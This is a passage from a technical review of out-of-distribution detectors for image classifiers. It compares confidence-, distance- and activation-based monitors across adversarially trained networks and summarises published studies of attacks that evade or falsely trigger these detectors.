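When MSP is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, so the energy is almost exactly the negative of the maximum logit. The energy and maximum-logit scores then rank inputs in nearly the same order. The difference between the energy and the negative maximum logit can be larger for uncertain predictions, but it never exceeds ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

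Keeping the overall level of the logits helps if familiar images have higher logits, but cross-entropy training does not ensure that they do. Overlapping features also affect both scores, because both are computed from the final layer. The maximum logit can fail even without adversarial training, as it did on networks trained with MixUp, CutMix and the newer TorchVision recipe.

Misclassified familiar images also remain a problem because they hurt output-based detectors in general, not just MSP. Switching from MSP to another score would have helped little on Zhu and colleagues' robust networks.

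### Raising the temperature during training

A different proposal is to change the temperature in the training loss. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, divided the logits by a temperature τ during training, then tested and attacked the networks at τ = 1. The main experiments used no adversarial training. The attacks were a 20-step PGD and C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works on the gaps between logits. Both had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

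| Training τ | Unmodified images | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At τ = 50, the network seems almost immune to PGD, but its accuracy under C&W is 57 points lower. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 36%, and probably lower, because this version of C&W was weak. It left the ordinary network with 19% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

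Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to how networks trained at a high temperature position the classes. An image's features are about equally far from every wrong class, so an untargeted attack has no obvious direction to follow. They acknowledge that the networks are vulnerable to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. They count attacks that pick their own target as targeted, including two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard test. They report no AutoAttack results.

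Numerical rounding offers a simpler explanation. To reach the same training loss at τ = 50 as at τ = 1, a network needs logit gaps 50 times as large, so a gap of 3 becomes 150. When PGD computes the loss at τ = 1, the wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. This would also fit the sudden jump between τ = 10 and τ = 30, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and can work with a very small one until it rounds to zero.

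Extreme confidence can hide a text classifier's vulnerability to attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used a very low temperature to push a film-review classifier's confidence close to 100%. This changed none of its predictions, but its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. When they recalibrated a copy of the classifier, searched for attacks on the copy and applied them to the overconfident original, accuracy fell back to 20.5%.

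The same check would suit the image networks. One would run PGD on logits divided by τ, then feed the resulting images to the original network. Dividing by τ does not change the predicted class, so any attack that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

A high training temperature may still bring some real benefit. When Raina and colleagues trained the text classifier at a temperature of 200, its accuracy under the word-substitution attack was 31.5% after recalibration, compared with 21.4% for similar training at the usual temperature. Xuan and colleagues combined a high temperature with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, applying it only to the loss on unmodified images. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. They call these results preliminary, and they tested only the PGD attack.

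Xuan and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution detection. Their method could make an MSP monitor harder to use, because very large logit gaps push many scores so close to 1 that rounding makes them identical. Raina and colleagues' overconfident text classifier had an average confidence of 99.98% on clean reviews and 99.95% on attacked ones, so a threshold would have very little room to separate the two. A deployer who raises the training temperature should therefore compute MSP at that temperature or use a score based directly on the logits.

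## Monitoring signals beyond output confidence

Instead of using the classifier's output probabilities, a monitor can measure how far an input's internal activations lie from those of the training images, check whether the prediction stays the same after small changes to the input, or ignore the classifier altogether. Distances and activation statistics depend less than output confidence on whether the classifier's answer is right, so the extra mistakes that come with adversarial training should affect them less. However, there is little direct evidence from adversarially trained networks, because most comparisons of these signals use networks trained in other ways.

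### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector treats each class as a cloud of points in feature space. Before deployment, an engineer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. The engineer also computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how widely features spread in each direction. For a new input with features h, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

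d(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives less weight to distance in directions where familiar images vary a lot and more weight where they vary little. A large score triggers an alarm.

For example, suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, with means of (6, 2) for airplane images and (0, 2) for bird images. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The final layer uses only h₁, and the airplane logit exceeds the bird logit by h₁ − 3.

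| Input | Features | MSP | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (4, 2.2) | 0.73 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| Apple | (6, 3.5) | 0.95 | 1.50 | 9.00 |

MSP and ordinary distance both rank the apple as more familiar than the airplane. The Mahalanobis score correctly ranks the airplane as more familiar because the apple is three standard deviations from the airplane mean on the second feature, which the final layer does not use.

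Features vary more within each class after adversarial training, which could make detection worse. In the example, if the standard deviation of the second feature rose from 0.5 to 1.5 and nothing else changed, the apple's score would fall to 1.00 and the airplane's to 1.02, so the detector could no longer tell them apart. In a real network with hundreds of features, how much detection worsens depends on the directions in which the features vary more. This may be why Song and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector got much worse on photographs but still detected handwritten digits and noise.

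K-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. The monitor stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new input is from its k-th nearest neighbour among them. With k = 50, an input looks familiar only if at least 50 training images are close to it, so being close to a few odd training images is not enough. Implementations often scale every feature vector to length 1 so that only its direction affects the distance.

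The stored features take up a lot of memory. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) puts the size of a search index over the full ImageNet training set at about 10 GB. Storing features from fewer images can make detection much worse. On a vision transformer, KNN had an AUROC of 77.8% with all the training images but 44.8%, worse than guessing, with 1% of them.

### Activation statistics, decision boundaries and reshaped activations

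GRAM uses activations from several layers instead of only the last. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a map of where in the image it responds. Multiplying two channels' maps point by point and adding up the results gives a large number if both channels respond in the same places. These numbers, one for each pair of channels, form the layer's Gram matrix. GRAM records the range of each number across the training images of each class. At run time, it adds up how far a new image's numbers fall outside the ranges for the predicted class. A picture of an apple that the classifier confidently calls an airplane can still trigger an alarm if it activates combinations of channels that pictures of airplanes do not.

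The fast decision boundary detector (fDBD) measures how far the features would have to move before another class tied with the predicted one. If ŷ is the predicted class, z the logits and w_c the final layer's weights for class c, the distance to the boundary with class c is:

D_c = (z_ŷ − z_c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖

The detector's score is the average of D_c over all the other classes, divided by the distance between h and the mean training feature. A low score triggers an alarm. If a training method halved all the final layer's weights and biases, the logit gaps would halve but the score would stay the same. The score still depends on logit gaps, so detection can get worse if they shrink more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

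ReAct and SCALE change the activations and then compute an energy score from the resulting logits. ReAct caps each activation at a limit, because unfamiliar images tend to produce a few unusually large activations. Suppose a familiar image has activations of (2, 2, 2), an unfamiliar one has (9, 0, 0), and each image's largest logit is the sum of its activations. Without the cap, the unfamiliar image scores higher, 9 to 6. With a cap of 3, its activations become (3, 0, 0), and the familiar image scores higher, 6 to 3. SCALE multiplies all the activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones.

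Both methods rely on activation patterns that training can change. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports ReAct's FPR95 under four training recipes, none of them adversarial. The table sets it beside the earlier figures for the largest logit:

| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Newer TorchVision recipe | 77.5% | 88.6% |

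ReAct nearly halves the error on the standard network, but it does worse than the plain logit on a network trained with the newer TorchVision recipe. Adversarial training could also disturb the pattern that ReAct relies on, so good results on a standard network might not hold after adversarial training.

### Monitors that ignore the classifier

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and a large difference triggers an alarm.

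The alarm threshold therefore stays valid when engineers retrain the classifier. But the autoencoder can't indicate which familiar images the classifier gets wrong, and it may rebuild some unfamiliar images so well that it fails to flag them. Even so, only the Mahalanobis detector still outperformed the autoencoder on Song and colleagues' ImageNet images after adversarial training.

The signals differ in what an engineer must prepare and in how much they slow the system down. The table includes perturbation agreement, which requires running the classifier again on slightly altered copies of the input.

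| Signal | Prepared in advance | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance matrix | One distance per class |
| KNN | Features of the training images | Search for the nearest ones |
| GRAM | Ranges for each class and layer | Gram matrices at several layers |
| fDBD | Mean training feature | One boundary distance per class |
| ReAct, SCALE | Clipping limit or percentile setting | Final layer computed again |
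| Perturbation agreement | Choice of alterations | One forward pass per altered copy |
| Autoencoder | A second trained network | One pass through that network |

The means, ranges and limits in the first five rows come from the classifier's activations, so an engineer must recompute them after adversarial training.

### How detectors compare across training methods

A drop in classifier accuracy affects some detectors far more than others. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with separate results for correctly classified and misclassified familiar images. The values are averages over all 56 ResNet-50s in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. The last column uses the weighted-average formula given earlier to estimate how much AUROC would fall if only accuracy changed, dropping from 76.2% to 54.6% as it did with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

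| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified | AUROC, misclassified | AUROC, right against wrong answers | Fall from lost accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 5.0 points |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 1.1 points |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% | 0.0 points |

GRAM scores a misclassified airplane as no less familiar than a correctly classified one. This makes it a better detector of unfamiliar inputs when accuracy is low, but useless for spotting the classifier's errors. Adversarial training makes these errors more common, and a deployer who then replaces MSP with GRAM would lose all warning of them. Running both monitors would cover both tasks but produce more false alarms.

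Among the less accurate networks, most of which had adversarial training, detection fell steeply for MSP and the entropy-based GEN but only modestly for KNN and fDBD. This is the best direct evidence on robust networks, and it suggests that KNN and fDBD lose less detection performance than MSP under strong adversarial training. The size of the advantage is unclear because Krumpl and colleagues only plot each detector's results on these networks and give exact figures only for the average of all 21.

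Average losses across all the training methods are reported for two detectors. Compared with the standard network, GRAM's AUROC was 1.74 points lower and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. The mean loss over all 21 detectors, calculated from the published averages, was about 4 points.

These figures cannot show that GRAM or fDBD holds up under strong adversarial training. Only 14 of the 55 non-standard networks were adversarially trained with a budget above zero, and several of those budgets were very small. If GRAM had lost 18 points on the network trained at 8/255, its average loss would have risen by only a third of a point.

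SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM at 6.54. But SCALE's results varied widely, and it did best or nearly best on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that researchers have fitted such methods too closely to the activation patterns of standard training. GRAM's scores were more consistent, which matters more to a deployer about to change the training method.

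The same study split the variation in AUROC into its sources. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, the training method alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The interaction between training method and detector accounted for another 21%, and for about a third when near-OOD images were left out. The best detector therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained, and a ranking based on standard networks is a poor basis for choosing a monitor for a robust one.

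GRAM was also stable on handwritten digits and synthetic images, where results for some other detectors varied most. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that early layers retain information about these simple images that the final features lose. Using early layers could therefore help with adversarially trained networks, which can become worse at detecting obviously foreign inputs, but testing this would require comparing early and late layers in the same robust network.

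### Why MSP did well on some robust networks

Zhu and colleagues found that MSP was close to the best of nine scores on robust networks, which seems to contradict this picture because the nine included KNN and Mahalanobis. Much of the conflict probably comes from their choice of measure. Rejecting misclassified familiar images also lowers the detection error rate, and MSP does this well while distance-based scores do it poorly.

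The choice of which images count as familiar can change which score performs better. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, on a standard ResNet-50. MSP's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all the ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

MSP also did well in their tests without adversarial training, with the lowest average error of the nine scores on standard VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. On the standard VGG-19, KNN accepted more than 98% of the images from each of the four sets of new classes, at a threshold meant to pass 99% of correctly classified training images. Adversarial training cannot explain that failure, which may come from the architecture or KNN's settings. Krumpl and colleagues, who chose the number of neighbours separately for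 each ResNet-50, found an average AUROC of 87.9% for KNN.

The choice of detectors also matters, because Zhu and colleagues' nine did not include GRAM or fDBD, which were among the most stable in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison. MSP is therefore still a reasonable choice for a deployer who mainly wants to reject wrong answers. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the evidence favours distances and activation statistics, though not conclusively. A direct test would measure how well MSP, KNN, GRAM and fDBD perform each task on the same series of robust networks.

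### Multi-scale Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance can fail on standard networks too. To address this, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) proposes GOEN, which combines features from an early and a late stage of a ResNet-18. The early stage responds more to texture and colour, and the late stage more to the type of object. GOEN scales the combined features to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines this distance with the entropy and the similarity between the input and the closest class mean.

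Ray trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar input: house numbers (SVHN), 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. These are the AUROC values:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.9% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 60.7% | 57.5% | 85.6% | 67.9% |
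| KNN | 85.0% | 84.9% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| GOEN | 93.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 94.8% |

GOEN had an advantage on two of the three tests, because Ray trained its small network on noise and on other pictures of house numbers. The CIFAR-100 classes are a fairer test, and GOEN still did best on them. But its classifier was 93.1% accurate, while the one used for the other three methods was 87.1% accurate, which could account for part of the gain.

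It is hard to tell how much the early features contribute. A version with only late features averaged 92.7%, one to two points below the versions with both. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and over five runs one version of GOEN had a standard deviation of 0.85 points.

The finding in the title is uncertain for the same reason. Adding CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together, lowered the average from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray concludes that very tight clusters harm detection. If so, the wider clusters seen after adversarial training are not necessarily harmful in themselves, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

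Scaling the features to length 1 probably matters more. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a standard ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 63.6%, while MDS++, a version with this scaling, had 82.5%. Engineers should therefore test Mahalanobis distance with scaled features before rejecting it for a robust network. Ray's comparison does not show how well this works after adversarial training, because neither GOEN nor the methods compared with it used an adversarially trained classifier.

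### Combining confidence with what the classifier leaves out

CORE, the method that gives Yang and colleagues' paper its name, splits an input's features into two parts. One part lies along the weight vector w of the predicted class, and the other, the residual, is everything at right angles to it:

h∥ = (h·w / ‖w‖²) w  and  h⊥ = h − h∥

Only the component of the features along the predicted class's weight vector, w, affects that class's logit. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0) for the airplane class, and an airplane and an apple have features (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2). Both have an airplane logit of 3, but their residuals, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), point in different directions. If airplanes in the training set usually have residuals along (0, 1, 0), the direction of the apple's residual distinguishes it from them.

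Before deployment, CORE computes the average residual direction for each class. At run time, it computes the cosine between a new input's residual and the average direction for the predicted class. This cosine is 1 for the airplane in the example and 0 for the apple. CORE then puts the cosine and the energy score (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar) on a common scale and adds them. This takes very little extra computation, and the stored directions for ImageNet take up about 8 MB.

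Yang and colleagues tested CORE and 16 other scores on five networks. The table shows average AUROC for some of them:

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.8% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Energy | 82.0% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| SCALE | 86.7% | 71.0% | 80.4% |
| MDS++ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| CORE | 86.7% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

On the ResNet-50, CORE only matched SCALE. Its main advantage was consistency. Its AUROC never fell below 80.8%, while SCALE's dropped sharply on the vision transformer. For the ImageNet networks, methods that needed training images received only about 13 per class, which suits CORE better than KNN. CORE is also weaker at detecting classes similar to the training classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it was two points worse than the best score at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

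Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts of the score fail on different inputs because they come from perpendicular directions. The separation is only partial because the energy score includes the logits of the other classes, which can depend on the residual. In two of the tests, the correlations between the parts were 0.30 and 0.40, low enough for each part to catch some inputs the other missed.

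None of the five networks had adversarial training. One came from RobustBench, but its training used AugMix, data augmentation meant for everyday image corruptions. CORE could help a robust network if adversarial training mainly shrinks the logits and leaves the residual directions intact. If adversarial training also scatters the residuals within each class, both parts of the score could get worse.

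### Agreement under perturbation

A monitor can also check whether a prediction stays the same under mild image changes that should not affect it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six such changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, higher brightness, higher contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability S is the share of changed images that keep the original predicted label, and confidence deviation D is the average change in the top probability. The consistency score is the average of S and 1 − D. If five of the six changed images keep the label and the average confidence change is 0.06, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

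The consistency score requires seven forward passes, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction. On unmodified familiar images, it usually did no better than MSP at separating right from wrong answers. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, its AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for MSP and 70.0% for label stability alone. On 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, MSP's lead narrowed to 1.6 points, but the consistency score beat MSP in only 3 of 42 runs.

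A simple inequality explains most of this. Let γ be the gap between the top two logits, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits when the image changes. The label can flip only if:

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

To overturn a gap of 3, for example, the logits must move a total distance of at least 2.1. The original output already contains the gap, γ, so agreement adds information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same gap. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

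Stable predictions can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one ResNet-18 kept the same prediction under 91% of the changes but classified only 63% of the images correctly. A model could label an apple "airplane" under all six changes.

Agreement is more useful when something has distorted the confidence itself. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it identified mistakes better than the logit gap did, but this gain did not carry over to other kinds of corruption. Its advantage was clearest on in-distribution images altered with PGD to force wrong answers. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, agreement separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for MSP. MSP fell below 50% because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones.

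That attack did not account for the monitor. Kalita and Singh also ran a stronger attack on four of the networks. It pushed the prediction away from the true label while penalising any change in label or confidence under the six alterations. This attack could evade the monitor, but it changed the classifier's answer much less often, so the monitor still made the attacker's task harder.

None of the study's five groups of models was adversarially trained, so it is unclear how well agreement would work on a robust network. Adversarial training makes the logits change less when the image changes, which should prevent some label flips. But it also narrows the gaps between logits, so the changes that remain are more likely to flip the label.

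## Unfamiliar inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker who can make small changes to images can defeat most monitors on a classifier with standard training. Adversarial training gives some protection, even though it makes unmodified unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Many tests can overestimate that protection because they use attacks that target the classifier but not the monitor.

### Two ways to attack a monitor

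Suppose a monitor accepts an input x when its score S(x) is at least a threshold τ. An evasion attack starts from an unfamiliar input and looks for a small change δ that makes the monitor accept it. A false-alarm attack starts from a familiar input and looks for a change that makes the monitor reject it. In symbols, with a perturbation budget of ε:

- Evasion: x is unfamiliar, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and S(x + δ) ≥ τ
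- False alarm: x is familiar, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and S(x + δ) < τ

*HALO* calls these OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks. With the MSP threshold of 0.60 from the earlier example, an evasion attack must raise the apple's score from 0.48 to at least 0.60, and a false-alarm attack must lower the airplane's score from 0.94 to below 0.60.

Evasion removes a warning that the system needed. *HALO* gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its monitor flags fog as unfamiliar. After an evasion attack, the car would not slow down. False alarms can make a system unusable, or lead its operators to switch the monitor off.

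Attackers can also use unfamiliar images to overload the people who review a classifier's decisions. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered 30 pictures of digits, clothing and random noise that a commercial content-moderation service had rated safe. The service then placed all 30 in objectionable categories such as "explicit" or "drugs".

### Why a stable class does not protect the score

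Robustness usually means only that the predicted class stays the same, and a false-alarm attack can succeed without changing the class. The earlier perturbation that moved the airplane's logits to (1.5, 1, 0.8) left the prediction unchanged but lowered the MSP to 0.48, which is low enough to cause a false alarm. Adversarial training penalises this fall in confidence, so it makes false-alarm attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

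Evasion attacks can also leave the predicted class unchanged. Suppose the apple starts with logits of (1.5, 1, 0.8) and the attacker changes them to (3, 1, 0.5). The classifier predicts "airplane" both times, but the MSP rises from 0.48 to 0.82. Adversarial training did not include perturbed apples, so it does not directly prevent this.

Sehwag and colleagues tested how far robustness extends to attacks that start from unfamiliar images. They attacked a Wide ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using the same ℓ∞ budget of 8 as in training. Each attack was designed to make the network predict a specific class, either a random one or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. The confidence figure for CIFAR-10 covers only correctly classified images.

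| Starting images | Average confidence before attack | Success, random class | Success, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 93% | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| MNIST digits | 81% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 74% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 | 75% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 52% | 87.9% | 7.1% |

When the target class was random, attacks on unfamiliar photographs succeeded about twice as often as attacks on familiar ones, and attacks on noise succeeded almost four times as often. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which does not account for attacks that start from unfamiliar inputs. Lower initial confidence probably also contributes, because a weaker prediction is easier to overturn. The gap was much smaller when the attacker targeted the least likely class, and the digits were harder to attack than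 the familiar images.

These success rates do not directly measure how often attacks evade a monitor, because the network had none in this test. But the network's average confidence was 86% on successfully attacked noise, compared with 52% on unmodified noise, so these attacks would also make a confidence monitor less reliable.

### Detection under attack, before and after adversarial training

Song and colleagues attacked complete systems, each combining a classifier with one of the six detectors from their CIFAR-10 experiment, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The attacker knew the whole system and had two goals: to get an unfamiliar image past the detector, and to make the classifier assign it to a chosen class. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs. "Both goals" is the share of images that passed the detector and were assigned to the chosen class.

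| Detector | Standard training: accepted | Standard training: both goals | Adversarial training: accepted | Adversarial training: both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 97.1% | 97.1% | 57.3% | 39.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.6% | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.7% | 87.1% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 82.5% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 25.6% |
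| Deep-SVDD | 99.5% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 41.5% |

With the standard classifier, every detector accepted more than 80% of the altered photographs. But the autoencoder rejected all the altered digits and noise, and the Mahalanobis detector rejected all the altered noise.

Adversarial training made this attack much less successful. ODIN accepted 49.2% of the altered images, down from 100%, and only 20.0% were both accepted and classified as the attacker's chosen class. But the training also made ODIN worse at detecting unfamiliar images that had not been altered, and it accepted 72.8% of unmodified ImageNet photographs.

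The 49.2% figure understates what an attacker could achieve. On the robust network, ODIN accepted more unmodified photographs than altered ones, so an attacker who only wanted to pass the monitor would have done better by leaving the images alone. The altered images probably did worse because the attack aimed for a chosen class. Moving an image towards a new class first lowers confidence in the old one, and on a robust network the attack may run out of budget while the probability is still split between the two.

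The autoencoder's results support this explanation. The autoencoder does not use the classifier, so adversarial training cannot have made it harder to fool, but its acceptance rate still fell from 82.5% to 53.5%, the same as for unmodified photographs. The "both goals" columns are therefore the better measure of how adversarial training affected this attack. An attacker with no preferred class could get at least 72.8% of the ImageNet photographs past ODIN.

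Attacks on the detection score alone avoid this problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 networks with standard training. These are the AUROC values for MSP:

| ℓ∞ budget | False-alarm attack | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| 4/255 | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| 8/255 | 27.9% | 3.8% |

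At a budget of 8/255, an altered unfamiliar image scored higher than an unmodified familiar one in about 96 of 100 random pairs. The energy score, GEN and ODIN did about as badly. The boundary-distance detector fDBD did better, with an AUROC of 17.9% under evasion attacks, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

*HALO* reports comparable tests of a network trained with TRADES, the adversarial training method that keeps predictions on original and perturbed inputs similar. Both studies used ResNet-18 networks, 40-step PGD attacks and the same six sets of unfamiliar images. The table compares their AUROC values for GEN at a budget of 8/255. The values in the TRADES row are averages over the six sets.

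| Training | False-alarm attack | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| TRADES | 57.6% | 60.5% |

Any differences in the details of the attacks would be unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points under evasion attacks. Adversarial training on familiar images gives real protection here, even on unfamiliar ones. The protected monitor is still weak, as its AUROC was 72.0% without any attack and fell to 46.1% when the attacker altered both kinds of image.

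### Robustness on familiar inputs, outliers or both

*HALO* compares the two kinds of robustness using the two-dimensional example described earlier, in which familiar classes and outliers lie in separate squares. In this example, a classifier and monitor could handle every allowed perturbation correctly, so any failure comes from training.

The experiment compares four small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units and an MSP threshold of 0.9. All four learn to classify the familiar points and to give uncertain predictions on the outliers. Three of them also have a robustness term like the one in TRADES. The networks differ in where this term applies:

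| Robustness term applies to | Altered familiar points | Altered outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Some cause errors | Some pass as familiar |
| Familiar points only | Handled correctly | Some pass as familiar |
| Outliers only | Some cause errors | All rejected |
| Both | Handled correctly | All rejected |

All the networks were trained on outliers, and even the first detected unmodified outliers perfectly. The second network resembles an adversarially trained classifier, but has the advantage of that outlier training. It gave the correct class throughout the region an attacker could reach from the familiar squares, but an attacker could still move some outliers into areas where its confidence was above 0.9.

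The split is cleaner on the plane than in image networks, where TRADES gave some protection against evasion without training on outliers. In those networks, smoother behaviour around familiar images can partly carry over to unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that robustness on familiar points is not enough, but it tests only outliers from the same squares as in training, so it can't show whether training on one set of outliers protects against new kinds.

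### Earlier defences under a stronger test

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) retested OOD detection methods that several teams had claimed were robust. Some of the earlier tests used budgets as small as 1/255, and others attacked only the classifier. The new tests used PGD to attack the detection score itself, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and averaged the results over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

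The table gives the AUROC of MSP on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less clean accuracy. OSAD adds feature-denoising layers and a training task of rebuilding the clean image.

| Network | No attack | Familiar altered | Unfamiliar altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, standard training | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
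| Adversarial training | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| OSAD | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that almost all the earlier defences did worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 50%. This was clearest when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, where the best AUROC for any earlier defence was 41.5% across four detection scores. When the attacker altered only one kind, a few combinations of defence and score stayed above 50%, including some with HAT and with a defence that also trains on altered outliers.

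Altering both familiar and unfamiliar images is a much harder test because the changes add up. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.90, an unfamiliar one scores 0.70, and an attacker can move any score by 0.15. Raising only the unfamiliar score gives 0.85, so the ranking stays correct. Lowering the familiar score to 0.75 as well reverses the ranking.

The column to use depends on what the likely attacker can alter. Someone who submits images to an online service can alter their own unfamiliar images but not other users' familiar ones, so the "unfamiliar altered" column applies. Someone who can tamper with a camera feed could alter everything the classifier receives.

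After ordinary adversarial training, MSP did slightly worse than guessing under evasion attacks, while GEN on the TRADES network did about ten points better than guessing. The two results come from different networks, scores and test images. Neither would justify relying on a confidence monitor against attacks of this size.

### Attacks that ignore the monitor

An attack is a search for an input that makes a system fail. If the search optimises only the predicted class, it isn't designed to evade the monitor, so the monitor may be detecting traces that the attacker could have removed. If such an attack fails, the result gives only an upper bound on security. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the monitor, gives a tighter bound because it searches for inputs that evade the monitor.

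Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on OSAD's classifier with attacks on its detector. Attacking the classifier lowered accuracy to 41.9%, while the detection AUROC remained at 81.3%. Attacking the detector left accuracy at 77.7% but lowered the AUROC to 54.4%. A team that ran only the first attack would have missed most of the damage to detection.

The same weakness limits a study of 16 detectors by Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*. They attacked standard classifiers with familiar images and tested whether the detectors would flag the altered versions. PGD and FGSM, its one-step counterpart, changed the whole image, masked PGD changed one patch, and DeepFool looked for the smallest change that altered the class. None of the attacks took the detector into account. These are AUROC values for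 a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| KNN | 55.7% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| GRAM | 0.1% | 4.4% | 59.7% | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |

Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, though the two based on Mahalanobis distance, and only those, partly succeeded. PGD produces very high confidence in the wrong class, so MSP usually ranked the altered images as more familiar than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector caught nearly all of the PGD images but did no better than guessing against DeepFool, which makes much smaller changes. GRAM, which was very consistent across training methods, failed almost completely against PGD.

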